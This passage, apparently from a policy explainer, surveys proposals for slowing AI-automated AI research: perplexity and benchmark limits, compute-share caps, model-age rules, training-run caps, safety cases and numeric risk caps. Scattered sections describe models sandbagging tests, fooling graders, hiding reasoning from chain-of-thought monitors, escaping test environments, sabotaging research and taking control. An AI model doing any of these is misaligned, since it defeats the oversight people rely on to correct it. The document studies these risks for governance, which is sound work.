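GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. That gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at Epoch's rate. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The two indices differ by no more than two points for any of these models, so Anthropic's choice of private tests doesn't explain the gaps.

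Tracking perplexity would have missed most of the progress of recent years. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), yet Epoch's index rose by 27 points between them. Perplexity has since become more informative because pretraining is improving again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) anticipated the wider problem, arguing that growth in pretraining had made the industry fairly transparent and predictable for regulators, an advantage that shrinks as companies find gains elsewhere.

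The size of the blind spot is partly measurable. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how well the base models underlying 19 reasoning models, all with weights anyone can download, predicted the same texts. He estimated that if perplexity stayed fixed, scores on Epoch's index would rise by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. That is 52% as fast (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly because companies under a cap would put more effort into the stages the cap doesn't cover.

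The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artifact. According to one critique, recent models predict code better simply because companies train them on more of it. Ivanov got much the same result with web pages and other text as with code, which weakens that explanation, though OpenAI's own test sample is small.

Kaplan also objects that a company can change its model's loss without changing what the model can do, by altering the training mix or the test format. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would spot this at once, but subtler changes are harder to judge, since a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several tokens at a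 time or to use an unusual tokenizer. Larsen and colleagues want technically competent auditors to read the training code and inspect the data.

Kaplan's last objection is that companies would respond to a limit on loss alone by turning to reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted by The Rupture Brief in its 2026 article *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*). One danger is that a model learns to fool whatever scores its attempts. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning and similar methods could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

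They would still welcome a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because others could add further limits later. Pachocki himself proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to oaoage. Kaplan's figures rule out perplexity as the only gauge, but they don't establish how much weight it should have beside other measures, and the two scientists may not disagree much about that.

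### When a low score is worth having

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A company might train a model to hide an ability that would put it over a limit. A model might also hold back without anyone at the company intending it, for instance if training had taught it that strong results lead to restrictions. Recent models are increasingly able to recognize what sort of test they are taking, which makes sandbagging harder to rule out. Either kind would make a benchmark index or a time horizon too low, since both depend on the model performing as well as it can.

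Private benchmarks are one defense against a company training its model to fail specific questions. An outside evaluator has to write the questions, keep them secret, and run the test without the questions ending up in the company's logs. Secrecy does little against a model that recognizes tests by their general style and underperforms on all of them.

Evaluators can go further by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it on solved examples of a task, and then testing it again. A model is unlikely to learn a difficult skill from a few examples, so a sudden jump in performance suggests that it already had the skill. Larsen and colleagues propose this kind of training to recover abilities that a company has deliberately obscured. They also raise the possibility that some training data could worsen perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, in a way that is hard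 to undo. Fine-tuning requires deep access to the model and correct solutions to train on, which may not exist for research that no human has done.

Evaluators also need to test models that the public can't use. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model that Mowshowitz places a further step ahead of GPT-6.2. Such gaps would widen if progress sped up or the company held back its best models for longer.

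IFP would therefore have companies publish how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones on every measure. This is one of a long list of indicators meant to show how much of AI research AI is doing:

- changes in the number of human research staff and in the use of AI for research
- the compute spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed
- the size and difficulty of the tasks that companies delegate to AI, and how often a human reviews or steps in on each type
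- each company's rate of progress in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips, with separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning, data and other sources
- the division of actual compute between training, other research and serving customers

IFP also wants benchmarks for specific research tasks, such as debugging, chip design, choosing hypotheses and setting a team's direction. It asks for results on long, messy tasks and for researchers' impressions.

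Most of these figures would come from a company's staff and computing records, so a model could not lower them by doing badly on a test. But if a researcher picks a question and an agent plans and runs the experiment, the company has to decide who designed it, and two companies could report the same work differently. The breakdown of progress by source would help with the dispute over perplexity by showing how much each company was gaining after pretraining.

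US law requires companies to disclose very little of this information, but IFP advises against forcing them to publish it. It would limit legal mandates to information about how companies manage risks. It asks employees to press their managers for voluntary disclosure. IFP considers the commercial objections manageable because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the industry-wide technical figures. That argument is weaker for figures about a single company, which rivals do not have. IFP responds that the public interest in these figures is extraordinary, though it would keep some cutting-edge breakthroughs from the public.

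## Limiting the computing power and the AI models used for AI research

AI research needs chips, AI models and people, and a government could restrict any of them. These inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, because an auditor can count the hours that chips spend on a task, or look up when a model finished training, without judging how capable the model is. About a week after the July statement, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, published a detailed proposal to restrict such inputs. Lifland and colleagues wrote it within days and call it tentative. They describe one rule for how companies divide their compute and another for which models companies may use in research, and they advise the government to adopt only one.

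### Dividing a company's compute

A frontier company uses its chips mainly to serve customers, to make models more capable, and to make them safer. Lifland and colleagues suggest that each company spend at least 70% of its compute running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, and that it publish the results of that research. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training runs, experiments and the AI agents that do research.

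Companies are probably far from these shares now. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that companies start with 50% of their compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. But Gan also cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. Free users would presumably count toward the 70% minimum, but that company would still have to switch a large part of its chips to serving users. It could at least earn money from those chips if it found enough customers.

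Raising the minimum share of computing power reserved for serving customers to 100% would pause frontier model training, because any chip not serving customers would have to sit idle. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order this with almost no preparation, as a stopgap until a more precise rule is ready. Companies could still weaken the pause by generating training data beforehand, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. When the pause ended, companies could immediately use all those chips for research again.

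The 25% minimum for safety research is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The company also knows far more than a regulator about what an experiment is for, and it has a strong incentive to label the experiment as safety research.

Publication is meant to remove that incentive. If a company secretly used its safety chips for capability research, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the published results for free. An auditor would only need to check that the company had published the work. The idea comes from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

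If companies had to publish everything, they would not want to run safety experiments on their best current code, and experiments on outdated systems may be less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore require companies to publish all results, and all code except for approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but auditors would insist on publishing any advance in capabilities. The minimum for safety compute would start at about 5%, low enough that companies would do little harm if they spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise it toward 25% once the arrangement was producing safety research without much capability research. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

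Foreign competitors could also read the published work. This is one reason the proposal limits publication to safety research while the United States acts alone. The same group, though, favors publishing all AI research under an international agreement.

The customer minimum also has loopholes. A company could sell access to its model to a friendly outside firm, which would have the model attempt a million programming problems and sell the correct solutions back as training data. The company's records would show chips serving a customer, but the chips would have been producing training data for the company's next model. A company could get a similar benefit by training on the records of ordinary customers' conversations. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything they keep from serving customers.

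The AI Futures Project revised the plan in November. The new version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would cap the share of compute that goes to capability research, and would count toward that share any customer work that later feeds into training. In its invented example, a company spends 64% of its compute directly on capability research and another 2% on customer work that it trains on, so 66% counts toward the cap. Companies could still learn from their customers, but only within the cap.

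### How much a smaller share would slow progress

A company that had been spending 50% of its compute on capability research would have to cut that to 5% under the August proposal. Some of the published safety research would improve capabilities anyway. Lifland and colleagues assume that this spillover is worth another 5%, which brings the effective share to 10%. The effect on speed depends on how strongly progress responds to compute:

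new pace / old pace = (new share / old share)^e

If e is 1, progress is proportional to compute. If e is 0.5, Gan's main assumption, progress is proportional to the square root of compute.

| Effective share for capability research | Pace if proportional to compute | Pace if it varies with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (before the rule) | 100% | 100% |
| 10% (5% plus spillover) | 20% | 45% |
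| 5% | 10% | 32% |

A year's worth of progress would take ten years in the most severe case and about two years and three months in the mildest. The company would still be improving its models in every case.

The right value of e probably depends on whether people or AI agents do the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. When people do the research, cutting the chips to a tenth doesn't change the amount of labor, so the pace falls only to 35% of its earlier level. When AI agents running on those chips do all the research, labor also falls to a tenth, and the pace falls to 10% because the exponents add up to 1. A cap on compute would therefore slow progress most when research was fully automated, although companies would soften the effect by choosing experiments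 more carefully and running agents that need less compute.

Tadepalli also thinks that compute has contributed more to the recent speedup than METR's study of Anthropic implied. A company whose researchers get more done with AI has a strong reason to give them more chips for testing their ideas. Tadepalli allows for this and estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the speedup, compared with METR's 80%. The estimate depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its research compute. If the estimate is right, it strengthens the case for limiting research compute.

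A cap on the percentage of compute used for research becomes less restrictive as the company's total compute grows, which the table doesn't show. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's data center capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 and could grow 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2027. At the 2.5-fold rate, a company that had cut its research share from 50% to 5% would be back to its original amount of research compute after two and a half years, though it would still have less than it would have had without the rule. To keep the slowdown going, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the number of chips.

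Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to care about the growth of compute as well as the share used for AI research. In their model, the growth rate of AI time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so halving one would halve the other. However, they assume that better software cannot set off runaway AI progress without more chips. If it can, as many of the July signers fear, limiting the growth of compute would slow AI progress less than they calculate.

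Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the revised plan's 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) by a year. They say a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they would use that time to set up something more lasting.

Gan considers the same trade-off from the customers' side, asking whether the chips for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The calculation uses an AI Futures Project example in which AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan assumes the regulator can reduce the AI services customers receive by up to 11.5% over the period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early in that period,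 cuts the risk to 51%. Slowing capability research as well lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

This result applies to a company that spends half of its compute on capability research, so it does not necessarily count against the August proposal, which gives customers more compute and capability research much less. When research takes more than about 64% of compute, taking the chips from it requires the smaller sacrifice. The company that devotes at least 73% of its spending to uses other than serving paying customers may well be above that threshold. The percentages come from assumed risks, so they are useful for comparing policies but of little use for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

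### Keeping the newest models out of research

The other rule in the August proposal would allow only AI systems that finished training at least nine months earlier to carry out AI research or help with it. Under this rule, a company could still train and sell newer models and use as many chips for research as it liked.

Time horizons give an idea of how much weaker the permitted models would be. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, a model's horizon as a share of the frontier's is

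2^(−age in months / 3.6)

Nine months is two and a half doublings, so the newest permitted model would have about 18% of the frontier model's time horizon. If the best model could complete half of 24-hour tasks, the company's researchers would have to use one with the same success rate on tasks of a little over four hours.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic will experiment with its own 14-day wait.

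| Required age of the model | Time horizon compared with the frontier |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% |
| 60 days | 68% |
| 90 days | 57% |
| 9 months | 18% |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model to estimate the effects of these waits. A 60-to-90-day wait beginning in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are all medians of very wide ranges. Postponing a pretraining run for six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates this delay.

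The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Lifland's estimate of four weeks for the later milestone is lower still, which makes sense because the company keeps working during each wait, using a previous model that is nearly as good.

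A nine-month rule would change the feedback loop much more. In the growth formula introduced earlier, research effort rises with the quality of current AI, which is why growth could become infinite within a few years. Under the nine-month rule, research effort depends on the quality of AI nine months ago. All the research done in any nine-month period comes from models that existed at the start of the period, so growth can't become infinite within that period, though it could still be faster in the next one.

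The rule also adjusts to how fast AI is improving. If horizons doubled only once a year, a nine-month-old model would have 59% of the frontier's horizon, so the rule would hold the company back only slightly. Lifland and colleagues hope this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI research will ever accelerate sharply, and who would therefore expect to give up very little. The group also likes two side effects. The public would get each new model before the company's own researchers could work with it, giving society some time to react. And if a model were capable of sabotaging research, or of training its successor to share its goals, the rule would delay its opportunity to do so.

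Companies could get around an age rule by running many more copies of an old model, since the rule does not limit compute, by giving it better software tools, or by training it further and still calling it old. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) offers an alternative wording that would allow any model no more capable than those the company had trained a set number of months before. Companies could then replace an old model with a safer or cheaper one of equal strength, but this would bring back the difficulties of measuring capability.

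Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could also try to avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to qualify. Lifland's estimates make what Lifland calls a generous assumption, that every small improvement has to wait. Lifland (2026) adds in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could run a forbidden model on chips that nobody was watching. Even an age rule would therefore need reliable records of compute.

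A stricter variant, a freeze, would bar every model above a fixed capability level from AI research, regardless of the model's age. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could impose a freeze alone only if that level were fairly high.

### Deciding what counts as AI research

To enforce an age rule, an auditor has to recognize AI research when a model does it. Amodei describes such research as a broad spectrum. For years, AI companies have used models for routine jobs such as speeding up the mathematical operations on their chips or writing code to filter data. At the far end, a model would build its own successor with no human involved. Much everyday work falls in between, such as when an engineer asks a model to fix a fault in a storage system that holds both customers' files and training data.

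Anthropic already sorts some of its customers' requests in this way. In June it began to limit the help that Claude Fable 5 gave with developing frontier language models. The announcement's examples, quoted in Willison (2026), include building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips. At first, Anthropic would not have told customers when the model was giving them less effective help. After a backlash, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead.

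An age rule would need almost the same mechanism, with the newest model handling ordinary work and an older one handling AI research. The incentives would differ, though, because Anthropic wants to stop rivals from using Claude to build competing systems and so has little reason to let doubtful requests through. A company sorting its own researchers' requests would have a strong incentive to be lenient, so an outsider would need to set the rules and check the results.

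The November plan for compute shares also depends on sorting jobs by type. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, and that AI systems and people then classify the jobs. Any job that improves capabilities at all would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running the AI agents that help with any of this. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't get large capability gains from work that falls outside the category.

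This is a considerable change from August, when publication was meant to avoid classifying research at all. The new plan still includes some publication, as each company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capability research.

Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, very low caps are the hardest to enforce. A company with a 5% cap on compute for capability research might really be using 11%, which would make its progress about 48% faster than intended if progress varies with the square root of compute. A company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, which would make its progress only about 18% faster than intended.

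Exceptions to an age rule would again require distinguishing safety research from capability research. Lifland and colleagues would prefer to let companies use new models for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Another option is to combine the age rule with a minimum for published safety research and ban safety research on the company's other chips, so that no one could disguise capability research as safety research there.

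### Capping the size of training runs

A government could also limit how much computation goes into a single model. The usual unit is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For the most common kind of language model, engineers estimate the figure for pretraining as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations, or about a month on 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at typical efficiency.

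The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put those between 10^22 and 10^24 under government monitoring. Ten H100 chips could reach the lower threshold in a month, so the rules would cover many university laboratories. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the upper limit. These limits would stop frontier training, as MIRI intends, but a government that only wanted to slow it could set them higher.

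This kind of cap avoids some of the problems with compute shares. It does not loosen as a company buys more chips. Developers can calculate in advance whether a planned run will exceed it, and no one has to decide whether the run is for safety or capabilities.

However, as methods improve, the same amount of training compute produces more capable models. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one trained today with nine times as much compute. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict some research into AI methods, which is much harder to police than large data centers.

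Gains from inference weaken the thresholds further. After training, a developer can let a model reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work with many copies of itself, and none of this adds to the training total. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of its attempts and a computer can check the answers. If the attempts are independent, 44 attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success. Reinforcement learning accounts for part of o1's lead over GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss, but o1 also uses more compute each time it answers.

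Inference can replace training compute. A developer can save a model's successful attempts at tasks and train the next model on them, so a threshold has to include the operations used to generate the data as well as those used to train on it. Otherwise, companies could move much of the computation to a stage that the threshold doesn't cover. Compute shares handle this better because they include all the chips used for capability research, whether they train models or run them.

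### Which control slows what

Compute shares and age rules slow AI at different stages. In the earlier example of the growth formula, the first doubling of AI quality takes a year and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. If a compute limit reduces the pace to 32% throughout, every doubling takes about 3.2 times as long. This adds more than two years to the first doubling, six and a half months to the fifth, which would have taken three months, and only five weeks to the tenth, which would have taken 16 days.

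Lifland and colleagues find the same pattern in their own model and consider it a drawback of compute shares. They would rather have the extra time later, when AI is more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. An age rule comes closer to that because it has little effect while AI is improving slowly, when a nine-month-old model is almost as good as a new one, and a much larger effect once AI is improving quickly. In their projections, the age rule allows faster progress than compute shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones.

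Extra time at low levels also has some value. If competitors can steal a company's models or copy them through distillation, it is better for the company to spend longer with models that are less dangerous in the wrong hands.

The advice to choose only one rule had changed by late November, when elifland and romeo thought that the best policy, leaving politics aside, would combine the two. The compute cap would slow progress immediately, and the age rule would have more effect in the long run. Between the two, they rated compute caps about equal to age rules or slightly better, and would support whichever was much more feasible. Hubinger, whose idea had shaped the August proposal, prefers to block companies from using new models internally. The AI Futures Project also considered limiting the risk that assessors find in a company's work, which could in principle work better than either rule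 but depends far more on judgment.

IFP's incentives to move chips and staff would apply only above a danger threshold, so it would not impose fixed shares on every company. The freed resources could go into serving customers, making models safer, building applications such as AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes), or making society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

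This plan would send compute to much the same places as the August proposal, but it also covers people, who could otherwise keep improving algorithms with fewer chips. IFP wants any such policy to be worth having even if automated research proves harmless, and to avoid penalizing the more cautious companies. It leaves open which activities should count, how strongly the government should steer the freed resources, and how long officials would have to act if capabilities were growing exponentially. Until someone answers those questions, the plan is easier to support than the August proposal but less ready for a regulator to enforce.

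Leicht would combine input limits, safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and direct limits on the speed of progress, introducing them one after another. He thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested that the company might move more of its compute from research to serving customers. The investor David Sacks, who doubts that recursive self-improvement is a good idea, has also argued for spending more on products. Leicht objects that companies can easily game such limits, for example through the resale of AI-generated data.

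Even so, Leicht does not think it is safe to wait for a perfect rule. If no better design is ready, politicians might shut down a company or two, ban new models, or order companies to use all their compute for customers. The last option is the pause that Lifland and colleagues would accept only as a stopgap.

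## Setting limits that rise only when safeguards are shown

A limit on compute or on the age of models slows a company whether or not its work is dangerous. A government could control the outcome more directly by letting development continue up to a stated level of capability or risk, then holding it there until the company showed that a stated safeguard worked. The wait would depend on how quickly the company solved the safety problem, so nobody could predict how much the rule would slow AI.

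### If-then thresholds

The simplest version is an if-then commitment, in which a developer agrees beforehand to take a particular step if a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, already sets such thresholds. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, described preliminary evidence that the company's coming Astra model might meet the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded with tighter security, more monitoring and more alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend. But OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results itself, so its competitors have little reason to rely on them.

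IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to draft industry-wide guidelines. CAISI would consult AI companies (including foreign ones), chipmakers and independent evaluators. The guidelines would state how much risk from automated AI research is unacceptable, how closely people must supervise such research, and which monitoring and security methods companies should prefer. They would also identify less risky lines of research.

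Crossing one of IFP's thresholds would lead officials to consider its plan for moving staff and compute to other work while keeping the companies commercially viable. Nothing would stop automatically. IFP doesn't think the present state of automation justifies such a move, and it doesn't ask anyone to commit to the guidelines. It thinks their main value is in making government and industry plan for the "day after" an explosive growth in capabilities. This makes the proposal easy to accept, but a company that crossed a threshold would know only that officials would discuss what to do.

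### The limits OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a firmer limit that no company would pass until its safeguards were good enough. Their argument starts with one safeguard that is getting weaker.

A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, in text called its chain of thought. OpenAI rewards the model for its results and tries not to reward or punish its chain of thought, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad plans from monitors that read the text. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called this approach the company's primary bet for checking how its models behave, and wrote that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets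 them do more without writing anything down.

Pachocki concluded in a September essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The essay called for "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

In November Pachocki proposed expressing such limits partly in perplexity. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the limits would hold until developers truly understood what their models were doing and had better tools for watching them, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would also agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims.

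Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They also want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

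Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even on a perfectly aligned model, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Most safety rules concern whether a model will misbehave, but this one would also require that people could still understand and overrule a model that behaved well.

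Neither Pachocki nor the Altman and Brockman post gives a number or a start date for the first limit. Altman and Brockman also don't name an enforcer or a penalty, as Constantin points out, and they leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had promised concrete policy proposals for pacing "soon". Downes (2026), in a brief commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the two principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the current text, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone, but it would be less fair if companies agreed on even one threshold and a way to test for it.

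Choosing the number will be hard because no perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", but Pachocki wrote in September that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence. A model can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at other things. A limit on how smart AI becomes "relative to people" would therefore need an agreed list of abilities, or some other definition that OpenAI has not yet supplied.

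Perplexity is more defensible as a gauge for the first threshold, which concerns monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the better a model predicts text after pretraining, the more its finished version can do without writing out its reasoning. If so, a limit on perplexity would partly limit how much hidden reasoning a model can do. Some changes to a model's design can increase hidden reasoning further, so the relationship isn't fixed. draganover wants every leading company to publish its models' perplexity scores alongside the length of task they can complete without written reasoning. That task length is closer to what OpenAI wants to limit.

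The same evidence suggests that a company could not get past the first threshold just by waiting. Its main monitoring tool gets weaker as its models improve, so it would have to build a new one. Pachocki hopes to combine chains of thought with monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. If nobody found a method that worked, an honestly enforced limit would become an indefinite pause.

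A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes always ends eventually. He also wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, but considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's current delay is somewhere between his approach and OpenAI's. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic chose the length of that delay itself. Under OpenAI's principles, training would resume only when the improvements were good enough, and someone would have to define "good enough".

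### Safety cases

The usual way to show that safeguards are sufficient is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system would be safe enough. The method comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The developer starts with one overall claim and breaks it into smaller, testable claims. For an AI training run, the overall claim might be that the model can't do serious harm outside the company before staff stop it. The smaller claims might be that the model can't easily leave its test environment and that staff would notice quickly if it did. Attempts to break out of the environment would test the first of these, and staged escapes would test the second.

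Most writing on safety cases is about deployment, but one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the details of OpenAI's guidelines. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it watches what the model does:

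- Staff and AI agents look for faulty training tasks on which a model could score well by cheating, and check whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior.
- The company keeps attacking its own test environments to find weaknesses, and stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.
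- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond to it.
- Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, the company immediately begins a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The dissenting report and the individual vetoes help keep a team from talking itself into a convenient conclusion, and auditors would get enough access to check the argument. However, everyone who holds a veto works for OpenAI, which loses ground to competitors whenever they use one.

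OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft maker knows what each part is supposed to do, whereas Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. A developer may therefore be arguing that a system is safe before learning what it can do.

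### A cap on estimated risk

Lifland and colleagues propose that outside assessors use such arguments to estimate risk numerically. The government would appoint several assessors and give them the same access to each company as an employee has. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's operations would cause an irreversible catastrophe within a stated period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a cap.

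In their example, which Gan borrowed, AI development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending with AI irreversibly in control. They suppose that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts would take 18 months at that speed, and that the cap could reduce the risk to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. They calculate that with three frontier companies, each could run an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

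The arithmetic is easy to check. If the risks at different companies are independent,

chance of avoiding catastrophe = (1 − monthly risk)^(companies × months)

If three companies each run a 1% risk per month for 18 months, the chance of avoiding the harm is 0.99^54, or about 58%. The total risk is therefore about 42%, close to the intended 40%. The 75% risk at full speed equals about 2.5% per company per month.

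But 18 months is how long the transition would take at full speed, and the cap exists to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues think that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone. If the transition took 30 months, a cap of 1% a month would allow much more risk in total, and more companies at the frontier would have the same effect:

| Companies | Length of transition | Total risk at 1% a month each | Monthly cap needed for 40% in total |
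|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 3 | 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 5 | 18 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 5 | 30 months | 78% | 0.34% |

A regulator would therefore need to set a limit on the total risk and tighten the monthly cap as the transition lengthened or new companies caught up. That total also depends on whether the companies' risks are independent. If all three would fail together, for instance because they relied on the same faulty technique, the total risk over 18 months would be only 17%.

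Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their cap, which would allow each AI company a 1% risk every month, is high. They compare it with aviation, where the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. An aircraft flying nonstop at that limit would take more than 1,100 years to accumulate a 1% risk, and an air crash doesn't threaten all of humanity. Lifland and colleagues based the figure on what the United States could achieve without falling behind, not on how much risk is acceptable. They would tighten the cap if China regulated its companies similarly and loosen it if China sped up.

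Even a cap this high might be extremely difficult to meet. A company might need plans for what to do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if the company caught a model trying to get unmonitored access to its data center. It would also have to convince the assessors that managers would follow those plans even when doing so was expensive.

Assessors have to agree on what counts as a takeover before they can estimate the risk of one. Lifland and colleagues suggest early markers, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data center, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. A government could still act on an early marker, but people would argue about whether a company had reached it. By the time a late marker was beyond dispute, it would probably be too late to act.

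### Incentives and judgment

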